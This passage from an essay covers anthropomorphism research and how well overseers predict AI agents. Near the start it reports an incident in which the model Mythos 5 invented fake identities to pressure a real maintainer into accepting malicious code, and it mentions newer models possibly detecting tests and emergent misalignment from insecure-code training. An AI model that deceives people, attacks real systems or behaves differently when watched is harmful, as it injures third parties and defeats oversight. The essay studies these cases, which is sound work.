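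The results are less surprising if we assume that Mythos 5's only goal was to complete the task. The maintainer being real doesn't change whether the attack would help, but an instruction not to attack may change what counts as completing the task. This reading was also made after the results were known, and it doesn't explain the three runs in which the model ignored the instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, and that the model's safety training carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions. They call their evidence for the role of training relatively indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

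Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the institute's summary. It found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That fairly describes inventing several people to pressure a stranger, but it is a less reliable guide to what the model would do next. A dishonest person would probably also have lied when questioned about the attack, whereas Mythos 5 often admitted that it would do harm.

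Newer Claude models attacked less often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran 100 simulated scenarios, in which Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage either, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles. An overseer who believed it had scruples would expect it to hold back even without those obstacles, but its stated reasoning gives little support for that expectation.

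### Selection and hindsight

People study incidents because something went wrong, so incidents are a poor sample of what AI systems do. The UK AI Security Institute ran its hacking challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems and no other cases as severe. Someone who examines only the bad cases can't tell how often the same mental model would have led to a false alarm in the rest.

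Any mental model also has to predict better than simple counting. If Anthropic's 43 runs are among the institute's 122, Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten bad runs. An overseer who gave every run an 8% chance of unsanctioned action would have a Brier score of 0.075. One who gave 21% for Mythos 5 and 1% for the other models would have a better score, 0.066, without attributing any motives to the models. Both sets of estimates are based on the known results, so real forecasts would probably score worse.

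The Hugging Face evidence went through several rounds of selection. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, most of them chosen because the agent had used the main message board. AI agents then searched these for interesting passages, and OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish thirty excerpts of reasoning word for word. The most human-sounding lines that readers have seen come from those thirty excerpts.

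Hindsight makes the incidents even harder to use as tests, because the opposite outcomes could have been explained too. If the agents had hoarded their discoveries and left the risks to others, Goedecke could have said that people do that too. If Mythos 5 had stopped once the summary described the maintainer as real, a critic of the human template could have attributed that to the summary's wording. One of the Hugging Face investigators titled an essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, so even someone who studies such agents professionally had not predicted all of it.

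The institute's replays are better evidence than the original attack because the researchers changed only what the model had been told. But they didn't ask anyone to predict the results beforehand, so nobody knows how many overseers would have got them wrong.

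## When people attribute human-like goals to AI

Experimenters can test what leads people to see human goals in a machine by changing one thing at a time and recording what people attribute to the machine. Psychologists first used this method with pieces of cardboard.

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described animate beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. A typical story had two men fighting over a woman. The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but eventually called the large triangle "he".

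The shapes had no faces or voices, so movement alone was enough for viewers to see human actions. The movement didn't have to be planned as a story, either. When a different group watched the film backwards, all but two of the 44 viewers still saw human actions, although they were asked what "kind of a person" each shape was. Their stories varied far more than those of the group that watched it forwards. One was about a man struggling with Fate and Evil, and another was about a prisoner and his executioner.

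Heider and Simmel also told 36 people to treat the shapes as persons and asked them to explain what the shapes did. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Their agreement did not make these interpretations accurate, since the disc was not afraid of anything. Heider and Simmel said explicitly that they wanted to know what produced an interpretation, not whether it was correct.

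In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford extended the question to computers, in research known as "computers are social actors". One experiment tested whether people would be polite to a computer in the way that, as Reeves and Nass (1996) explain, they are kinder about a book when its author asks for their opinion. Participants worked with a computer that then praised its own performance. A third of them rated it by answering questions on the same computer, a third on a computer across the room, and a third with pencil and paper. People gave the computer better ratings when they answered on it than when they answered on the other computer. The researchers had chosen experienced computer users because they would not think it sensible to be polite to a machine.

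This is good evidence that people apply social habits to computers, but not that they attribute goals to them. Someone can be tactful to a computer without having any idea what it might be trying to do.

### Knowledge, control and company

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three things make people more likely to anthropomorphize. Their theory includes the account of prediction by analogy described earlier. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) summarise the theory and the evidence for it in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*.

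One factor is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind. Things that look or move like a person bring it to mind most easily. Young children rely on this knowledge the most, but less so as they learn about other kinds of creature. Another factor is the need to understand, predict and control what is going on, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The last is the need for company. Lonely people are more inclined to describe pets and gadgets in human terms, and in one experiment, making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more humanlike.

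Each message like "I'll fix that now" from a coding agent brings to mind what the reader knows about people. The engineer overseeing the agent also needs to predict and control what it does. Loneliness probably matters more with companion chatbots than with coding agents.

### Unpredictable devices

Nobody had directly tested the need for control before Waytz and colleagues, who started with a survey. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have "a mind of its own" (a correlation of 0.52). In a second sample of 63, the correlation between malfunctions and saying the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires was 0.34. Surveys like these can't rule out other explanations. For example, people who know little about computers may have more trouble with them and also describe them more loosely.

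In one experiment, 32 people rated 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some participants read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other and that they could not choose which. Participants gave the unpredictable gadgets higher ratings for having a mind, intentions, consciousness and emotions, with an average of 2.02 versus 1.69 on a seven-point scale. The reported effect size is large (a Cohen's d of 1.03), but the gap is only a third of a point, or about a third of the standard deviation between participants. Both averages are near the bottom of the scale, so participants generally attributed little mind to either kind of gadget.

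Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so liking the gadgets can't alone explain the effect. People also didn't seem to regard randomness as a human trait. When the researchers asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement.

In another experiment, 55 museum visitors typed ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo, which answered at random. It said yes and no equally often to some visitors, yes eight times out of ten to others, and no eight times out of ten to the rest. Visitors attributed the most mind to the evenly split version (1.87 on a five-point scale, against 1.57 for mostly yes and 1.26 for mostly no), though the difference from the mostly-yes version could easily be chance. This fits poorly with the idea that people attribute goals when they see something steadily pursue an outcome,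 since Asimo wasn't pursuing any outcome and its least consistent version got the highest ratings.

In the experiment closest to an overseer's situation, Waytz and colleagues showed 63 participants videos of a robot, each cut off before the robot finished its action. They asked some participants to predict the endings and promised them a dollar for each correct answer. These participants rated the robot as having more of a mind than those who only watched did (2.20 against 1.65 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.56). Everyone saw the same robot, so the difference came from having to predict it. Those who only watched made no predictions, so the experiment can't show whether thinking of the robot as human-like helped people predict what it would do.

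In a final experiment, Waytz and colleagues reversed the direction. They told 42 people to describe a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, some in human terms and others as a detached observer would. Participants felt that they understood and could predict the things better after describing them in human terms. The difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers did not test whether participants could actually predict what the things would do.

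Together these results suggest a problem for oversight, although this is an inference and none of the experiments involved overseers. An agent's output surprises an overseer when the overseer's picture of it is wrong or incomplete. At that point the overseer has the least knowledge to draw on and the strongest need for an explanation. An explanation in human terms, such as "it panicked" or "it's hiding something", is always available and may leave the overseer feeling more able to predict the agent, whether or not the explanation is true. Harris (2020) describes a similar process in which people blame a malfunction on the thing's mind and so recover a sense of control.

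Experts may not often infer human-like goals from an AI's surprising output. Waytz and colleagues note that people may use a more suitable concept instead if one comes to mind. A programmer has many other ways to explain the output, such as a bug, a full context window or a badly written instruction. The output may also be so unlike anything a person would do that it reminds the overseer that the system is a machine. The inference is most plausible when the output looks like something a person might do for a reason, such as deleting a failing test.

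### Agency and experience

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think and act, including planning and self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel, including pain and pleasure. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) explains that people tend to hold a being responsible for its actions because of its agency, and to care how others treat it because of its experience. Some researchers split agency into thinking and planning.

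In this scheme, goals belong with agency, since planning means working towards them. An overseer could then think of an agent as high in agency and low in experience, roughly as the player in Dennett's example thinks of a chess computer.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, found that people who thought a language model had intentions also tended to think it had feelings. They asked people to rate language models on 40 capacities and looked at which ratings rose and fell together. "Having intentions", "having free will" and "holding beliefs" fell into a group that the researchers called emotional, along with capacities such as feeling happy. "Remembering things" and "doing computations" fell into a separate group that they called cognitive.

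One explanation is that "goal" has two meanings. A program that sorts a list has a goal in the sense that it works towards a result, and hardly anyone would deny that a language model has goals in this sense. "Having intentions" may also suggest a will of one's own. If so, an overseer who moves from "it is working towards passing tests" to "it intends to pass the tests" may attribute feelings to the system without meaning to.

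### Changing the description but not the system

Chen and colleagues collected these ratings in an experiment on how descriptions of AI affect what people believe about it. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. They based the videos on Dennett's three stances. One video presented language models as machines that predict the next word, one as tools with many uses, and one as companions.

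People who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale) and emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, were near the minimum in every group. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities, and found the same effect.

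The systems were the same whichever video people watched, so the difference came entirely from how the videos described them. This supports the view that human-like attributions often have little to do with what a system does. The results give less support to the idea that explaining how language models work would reduce these attributions. The machine video explained next-word prediction clearly, but people who watched it did not attribute noticeably fewer mental capacities to the models than people who watched no video.

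The companion video tested more than the intentional stance. Its narrator compares talking to a language model to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", whereas Dennett's chess player attributes a goal to the computer but not friendship. The video also came close to giving participants the answers, because it said that language models understand people and the survey then asked whether they do. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing the five capacities the video had mentioned, and the effect remained.

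The second experiment also gives some evidence about surprising output. Participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. If people explain faulty output by attributing a mind to the system, using Theta should have raised their ratings. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave lower cognitive ratings (5.41 against 5.83), and the tool group showed a similar drop. Emotional ratings, which included intentions, did not change detectably. Participants may have seen Theta's mistakes as incompetence, which they could explain without a motive. Chen and colleagues also did not test a reliable version of Theta, so the drop may have come from using any such system.

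Pauketat and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people attribute goals to AI. In four experiments with 2,702 American adults, they described an imaginary assistant called Corion and varied whether it was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and decide to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze came through the room. Participants then rated Corion's autonomy on a scale that included whether it could "decide their own goals".

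People who are told that an AI has feelings also expect it to set its own goals, which is the most useful result for oversight. In the experiment that mentioned only feelings (256 participants), those who read that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who read that it had no feelings (d = 1.64). The reverse also held in the experiment that varied only autonomy (254 participants), where reading that Corion was autonomous raised ratings of its sentience by about 30 points (d = 1.30).

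The link was much weaker in two larger experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, in which each description stated whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. Sentience still raised ratings of autonomy, but with a d of only about 0.4. People seem to infer an AI's goals from its apparent feelings mainly when they haven't been told about its goals. A developer could use this finding by stating plainly what an agent can start doing without being asked.

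All of this concerned a fictional assistant, so participants may have been following the logic of the story. Every version also put Corion, a system supposedly without feelings or goals, in a rather human situation: its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped.

### What the studies measured

These experiments often appear together as evidence about "anthropomorphism", but they measured different things.

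| Study | Question closest to goals | What else the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Heider and Simmel | Why each shape acted as it did | Character and emotion, in viewers' own words |
| Reeves and Nass | None | Politeness in rating a computer |
| Waytz and colleagues | Ratings of "intentions" and, in some experiments, "desires" | Consciousness and emotion, averaged with intentions into one score |
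| Chen and colleagues | Rating of "having intentions" | Other capacities, from remembering to feeling tired, and trust |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Rating of whether the AI can "decide their own goals" | Separate scales for feelings, moral treatment and threat |

Pauketat and colleagues provide the only clear evidence here on moral status. Describing Corion as autonomous made people somewhat more likely to agree that AIs in general deserve respectful treatment (d = 0.44). Describing it as sentient had a smaller effect, which was clear in the two larger experiments but could have been due to chance in the one that varied only sentience. The autonomous description also made AI seem slightly more harmful (d = 0.28 in the first experiment), but sentience had no reliable effect on perceived harm.

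Only Heider and Simmel recorded which goals people had in mind. The later researchers asked people to rate how much of a mind something had, or to what extent it had intentions. An overseer needs to know more than these ratings, because two engineers could both give a coding agent four out of seven for "having intentions" while one thinks it intends to help and the other thinks it intends to look good.

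### Literal belief or shorthand

Some of this language may be harmless shorthand, like Shanahan's example of a phone that "thinks" it is in the car park. Even Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the others, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow. One of their viewers told an elaborate story about a villain and two young lovers but kept joking about its two-dimensional setting, so she plainly knew she was writing about shapes. The 97% figure therefore measures how many people used the language of agents, and some of them may have used it for convenience or fun.

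Researchers have tried several ways to tell whether people believe a machine has goals or are only using shorthand. The simplest is to ask for literal answers, as Waytz and colleagues did in the gadget experiment. They told participants to take the questions "literally not figuratively", and participants still rated the unpredictable gadgets higher. But some may have ignored the instruction, and even a few such people could explain the rise from 1.69 to 2.02.

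Waytz and colleagues also scanned the brains of 23 people while they rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own. Unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is also active when people think about other people's minds. Activity there rose and fell with activity in other regions that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues cautiously conclude that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor". The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same region also helps process rewards and errors of prediction, as they acknowledge, and because anyone considering whether "a mind of its own" is a good metaphor for an alarm clock also has to think about minds.

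Another method is to observe whether people treat a computer as human-like even when they would deny believing that it is. Experienced users in Nass's research were polite to a computer, although they presumably knew it had no feelings to hurt. Nass (1992) called such responses anthropomorphism in the abstract of a talk titled *Computers Are Social Actors*, but Nass and Moon later argued that anthropomorphism can't explain them. They attributed the responses to social habits so well practised that people apply them without thinking. If they are right, asking people what they believe about an AI may not reveal how they will treat it.

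Rating scales like the one Chen and colleagues used also don't show whether people mean human terms literally when they apply them to AI. Someone who gives a model six out of seven for "remembering things" may mean that it remembers as a person does or only that it can repeat what the user wrote earlier. Participants were selective about which terms they accepted, though. Across all the groups, they gave language models an average of 4.60 for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for bodily ones.

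In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They found an ongoing contest between pictures of AI that range from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind". People choose between these pictures partly to cope with practical difficulties, such as explaining AI to colleagues and family or deciding who is responsible for its effects. The study has no effect sizes and, because it wasn't an experiment, can't show what causes people to attribute goals to AI. The findings do suggest that the same person may call a model a tool in one conversation and a mind in another without changing their beliefs.

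The difference between using human terms as shorthand and meaning them literally matters to an overseer when it changes a prediction. An engineer might say that an agent "got frustrated and deleted the test". If this is short for "it failed several times and then deleted the test", the engineer will expect another deletion after another run of failures. An engineer who means it literally may also expect the agent to calm down after a break or respond to encouragement. Asking engineers what the agent will do next would distinguish the two meanings better than asking whether it has feelings.

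## How accurate predictions are when people use humans as the template

He, Shorrer and Xia tested people's mental models directly in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (revised April 2026) by paying participants for correctly predicting what an AI would do. In the online experiment, run in January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine economic choices for themselves, then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user who faced the same problems.

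Four of the problems were dictator games, in which one person receives some tokens and decides how many to give to a stranger. In two others, participants decided how many tokens to wager on a bet. They also named the smallest payment that would make waiting an extra 30 days worthwhile, and tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The last problem was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do.

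Most of these choices depend on preference rather than skill. This makes them a fair test of the view that people can predict assistants well by using humans as the template, because defenders of that view expect the template to work best for predicting what an assistant will try to do.

Before predicting, participants read GPT-4o's instructions, which described it as a helpful assistant and the user as busy. They earned 100 tokens, worth ten cents, for each prediction within 10% of the model's average choice. They also predicted its choice in a tenth problem, a 200-token dictator game that they had not played themselves.

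### Predictions close to the human average

To compare accuracy across problems, He and colleagues used a measure they call relative prediction accuracy:

relative prediction accuracy = 1 − |P − Y| / (|P − Y| + |P − X|)

Here P is the average prediction, Y is the AI's average choice, and X is the average choice people made for themselves. The score is 1 if the average prediction matches the AI, 0 if it matches people, and 0.5 if it is equally far from both.

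For example, people with 100 tokens gave away 27.27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 31.68, but it gave away 48.94. The prediction was 17.26 tokens from the amount GPT-4o gave and 4.41 from the amount people gave, so the score is 1 − 17.26 / 21.67, or 0.20. This was the highest of the nine scores, and the lowest was 0.08.

| Problem | People chose | People predicted | GPT-4o chose | Accuracy score | Self-projection slope |
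|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give from 100 tokens | 27 | 32 | 49 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Give from 300 tokens | 80 | 90 | 143 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Give from 100, recipient gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Give from 100, recipient gets half | 28 | 30 | 39 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Wager from 100, 35% chance of getting back triple | 32 | 36 | 12 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Wager from 200, 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
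| Tokens in 60 days that match 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | 57 | 51 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess two-thirds of the average | 51 | 49 | 24 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, a pattern called anthropomorphic projection. The pattern is unlikely to be due to sampling error, because the 95% confidence interval for each score lies entirely below 0.5.

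However, the measure can overstate how accurate predictions are. In the wager from 100 tokens, people bet 32 on average and expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more, but it bet far less. Their prediction still scored 0.15 because the formula ignores whether the predicted difference from the human average is in the right direction. In the other eight problems, people correctly predicted whether the AI would choose more or less than they did, but greatly underestimated the difference.

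The researchers detected 11% of participants copying text from the page, perhaps to paste it into a chatbot. These participants made errors about 15% smaller than the others', and excluding them lowers the scores to between 0.05 and 0.17.

### Self-projection

Participants' own choices partly explain why their predictions differed. The slope in the last column of the table shows how much a participant's prediction rose for each extra token that the participant chose. If everyone had correctly predicted GPT-4o's average choice, the slope would be zero, because that average was the same for all participants. The slope ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

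He and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Someone with ρ = 0 and r = 1 predicts the AI correctly. A higher ρ means more self-projection, and a lower r means more anthropomorphic projection. The slopes estimate ρ and the accuracy scores estimate r. In the 100-token dictator game, ρ is about 0.35 and r about 0.20. Under the formula, a person who would give away 50 tokens predicts that the AI will give 40, and a person who would keep everything predicts 22. Both predictions are too low, and the selfish person's is further off.

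Participants projected themselves onto GPT-4o, but they were also missing something about the AI. If they had a rough idea of what it would choose and only shifted their predictions towards their own answers, r and ρ would add up to 1. They add up to between 0.28 and 0.60.

The tenth problem helps to rule out another explanation, that participants remembered and repeated their earlier answers, because nobody had an earlier answer to repeat. People who had been generous in the other dictator games still predicted a more generous AI. Their wagers were much more weakly related to this prediction, which suggests that participants projected generosity specifically and didn't simply favour high or low numbers.

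Self-projection can be reasonable, because a person who knows nothing about GPT-4o has few other clues, and an AI that learned from human text might well choose as people do. People's own choices also explained only 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions. But even when self-projection is reasonable, two overseers with different tastes will expect different things from the same agent, so at least one will be wrong.

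Experience with AI did not make people's predictions noticeably more accurate. Errors averaged a little over 30 points on a 100-point scale. People who used AI at least two days a week did better than the rest by only about a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance, and people with paid subscriptions were no more accurate than those without. This is not very surprising, since someone can chat with an AI every day without seeing it divide money with a stranger.

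### Predicting other people

In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other participants instead of an AI's. Their predictions were much more accurate than those about the AI. In the 100-token dictator game, they predicted that others would give 23.93 tokens, and the actual average was 20.13. In the prisoner's dilemma, they predicted 56% cooperation, and the actual rate was 55%. So confusing problems or general carelessness with predictions don't explain the errors about GPT-4o. The two groups took part months apart and differed in average age (37 and 44), so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap in accuracy is large.

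The new participants projected themselves onto other people about as strongly as the earlier ones had onto the AI. On average, the slopes for AI were 0.87 times those for people. When many people each assume that others resemble them, their mistakes largely cancel out, because the people they are predicting do resemble them on average. Their mistakes about an AI also cancel out, but this leaves a prediction near the human average, which may not match the AI.

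### What could change with newer models

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. They told it to reply with only a number or a letter, and calculated its average choice from the probabilities it assigned to the first piece of text in its answer. Coding agents usually reason before they answer, but GPT-4o had no chance to do so here. A model that worked through the odds of a bet might wager a different amount. In the prisoner's dilemma, people saw a table of payoffs while the model read a description, which may also have affected the comparison.

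The participants were members of the public with ten cents at stake on each prediction. An engineer who has worked with one agent for months knows more about it and has more to lose from a wrong prediction. The experiment also tested predictions of a model's average behavior, whereas an overseer needs to know when an agent will do something unusual.

The accuracy scores depend heavily on the model. He and colleagues also gave the problems to three other models and compared their choices with the predictions people had made for GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gave away 31.39 of its 100 tokens, almost exactly what people had predicted, so the score rose from 0.20 to 0.94 even though the predictions had not changed. Across the three additional models, five of the 27 scores were above 0.5. He and colleagues accept that future models may come closer to what people expect, and they hope others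 will measure this.

They expect self-projection to last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses. If people want different things and a model gives everyone the same answer, people whose predictions lean towards their own choice will be wrong however good that answer is. The argument is sound if people's predictions do lean that way, which the experiment showed only for January 2025. If a model adapted to each user, its choices really would resemble the user's to some extent. They think people would still overestimate the resemblance, because people project their current tastes even onto their own past and future selves.

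A later experiment, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), offers some support. Participants compared two AI agents, one based on data about their choices and the other on a prompt. They were often wrong about which matched their preferences better, or by how much. So tailoring an AI to its user doesn't guarantee that the user can predict it, although this experiment concerned the choice between two agents and did not measure self-projection.

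People asked what an AI will do may also answer with what it ought to do. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) studies what people think an AI ought to do. Participants judged how appropriate each possible division of money in a dictator game would be if a language model made it, and if a human did. These judgments describe norms, and someone who thinks an AI should share the money equally may still predict that it won't.

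### Trying other mental models on the same choices

The experiment can't show that people would have done better without the human template, because He and colleagues didn't give anyone a different mental model to use. The poor scores seem to suggest that the template misleads people, but one result points slightly the other way. Participants who agreed that AI decisions are similar to human decisions made errors about 8% smaller than those who didn't. The relationship was similar for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and weaker for the two smaller models.

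Defenders of the persona view could also reply that the Assistant isn't an average person. Marks and colleagues found that it most resembles helpful professionals, and a considerate professional might well split money evenly between two strangers. In the three ordinary dictator games, GPT-4o gave away 49 of 100 tokens, 143 of 300, and 96 of 200. A participant who guessed half each time would have earned all three bonuses.

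Imagining the same character gives a less accurate prediction in the prisoner's dilemma. One would expect a considerate professional to cooperate, but GPT-4o did so only 10% of the time. A character who cared mainly about the user's earnings would betray the other player but wouldn't give away half of the user's tokens. Someone who is generous when in control and guarded when a stranger could take advantage would do both, but a reader who thinks of this character only after seeing the table has explained the choices without predicting them.

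The view that overseers should attribute goals to AI systems without assuming human ones can be tested in the same way. The obvious goal is to earn the user as many tokens as possible. An overseer who attributed this goal to GPT-4o would predict that it betrays the other player in the prisoner's dilemma and requires almost no extra payment for waiting. Both predictions would be much closer than the participants' were. The overseer would also be closer in the guessing game. If they thought GPT-4o expected the other guesses to average 50, they would predict a guess of 33. GPT-4o guessed 24, and the participants predicted 49.

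In the other six problems, the same goal gives much worse predictions than the human template. It implies giving nothing away in the dictator games. It also implies betting everything on both wagers, since they return an average of 1.05 and 1.25 tokens for each token bet. GPT-4o instead bet 12 of 100 tokens and 123 of 200. As Dennett warned, a prediction from a goal fails if the predictor assumes the wrong goal, and leaving out human motives isn't enough to identify the right one.

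The four models also behaved very differently from one another, which is a problem for all of these approaches. With 100 tokens to share, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away nothing and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 1.5 Pro never cooperated, while GPT-4o-mini did so 93% of the time. All four are commercial assistants trained on human text, so no one could have predicted these differences by assuming that a model acts like a person or like a helpful assistant.

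The differences also make the participants' guesses look more sensible, because He and colleagues hadn't told them which model they were predicting. In the wager from 100 tokens, where people appeared to guess in the wrong direction, the four models bet 41 on average. The participants' prediction of 36 is therefore a fair estimate for an unknown AI, though a bad one for GPT-4o. An engineer who knows which model an agent runs on should be wary of using a general picture of "AI" to predict the agent's behavior.

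### Experts and emergent misalignment

Researchers who train and test models should be able to predict model behaviour better than members of the public. The best-known check on this concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code. Betley, Tan and colleagues explain in *Emergent Misalignment* that they discovered it by accident while studying whether models are aware of behaviour they have learned. They asked a model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered no.

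Before publishing, the team asked researchers to predict the result. To guard against hindsight, it did not reveal that it had already found something surprising. The researchers did not expect the result. Owain Evans, one of the team, described the survey in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

The conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* apparently refers to the same survey when it reports that a "pre-registered survey of experts failed to predict this result". In a pre-registered survey, researchers record their plan before collecting answers, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis later. Evans more modestly called it "a little survey". It measured how expected the results were, rather than collecting probabilities for many outcomes and scoring them. A Brier score from such forecasts would show whether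 experts are usually well calibrated and missed this one result, or are often wrong.

Emergent misalignment is well known for being surprising, so the survey has the same selection problem as the incidents of July 2026. It is good evidence that experts missed something important about how models learn, but it can't show how often they are wrong about ordinary behaviour. The experts also had to predict how new training would change a model, which was harder than predicting how an existing model would respond, as He and colleagues' participants did. An overseer has to make the same kind of prediction as the experts whenever a developer updates the model behind an agent.

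The survey doesn't favour any of the three views. The idea of simulated characters is older than the experiment, but Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the study, also states that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had predicted it. People who thought about models in purely mechanical terms hadn't predicted it either.

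The details of the effect are hard to predict, even for people who know about it. In a 2025 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Evans said that the same model might want to invite the architects of the Holocaust to dinner in one answer, and Gandhi and Martin Luther King in another. Asked why the model gave bad answers only some of the time, he said that "ultimately we don't know why you get these numbers". He added that even a thoroughly evil agent might hide that it was evil when answering a harmless question. So an overseer who correctly judged the model's character would still not know how often to expect bad answers.

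Filan then suggested that training the model for longer might make it malicious almost all the time, or might teach it to be malicious only when writing code. Someone reasoning from the Assistant's character could defend either prediction. In the one experiment the team had done, repeating the same training data barely changed how often the model was malicious. Evans's explanation was that once the model almost always writes insecure code, it has little left to learn from the examples.

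Filan also suggested that mixing in normal answers to normal questions might confine the bad behaviour to code. This reasonable intuition was roughly right in the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, where mixing largely confined the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the coding task. But Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in a talk with the same title as the conference paper, reported that a similar approach failed for medical advice. When they mixed bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects, the model did not learn to give bad advice only about medicine. To achieve that, they had to directly penalise changes in its behaviour outside medicine.

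Soligo and colleagues have since offered a partly mechanical explanation. Compared with learning only the narrow task, becoming broadly misaligned lets a network fit the training examples with a smaller change to its internal numbers, and small disturbances do less damage to what it has learned. These properties may eventually help researchers predict what a model will learn, but Soligo and colleagues measured them in cases where they already knew the outcome, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the measurements can predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) takes a related approach, using similarities in how a model represents different data to examine whether the effect is unexpected given the original model.

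Experts often test an idea on small models first, but such a test might not have revealed emergent misalignment. The Nature supplement reports almost no emergent misalignment in GPT-4o-mini after training on insecure code, and more in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. But Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in every model they tested, some far smaller, by using other kinds of harmful data such as bad medical advice. A researcher who experimented on a small model before 2025 could therefore have seen a clear effect or none, depending on the training examples.

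Minor features of the training data can mislead researchers even when they are studying the effect directly. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed enough to return misaligned models to normal. The researchers later found that response length largely explained this quick recovery. After they equalized the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Someone who thought of the model as a person who had turned bad and then reformed would have had no reason to check response length.

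## Whether watching a model's behaviour improves predictions

People who used AI often were no better than others at predicting GPT-4o's economic choices, but watching a model do the same kind of work it will do next should help more. An engineer who has seen an agent repair forty failing tests has good grounds for predicting how it will handle the next one. It is harder to predict from those repairs how the agent will handle a different job, such as moving a database, and most experiments on watching models study this harder kind of prediction.

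### From one answer to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe the inference with what they call the human generalization function:

b(x | x′, f)

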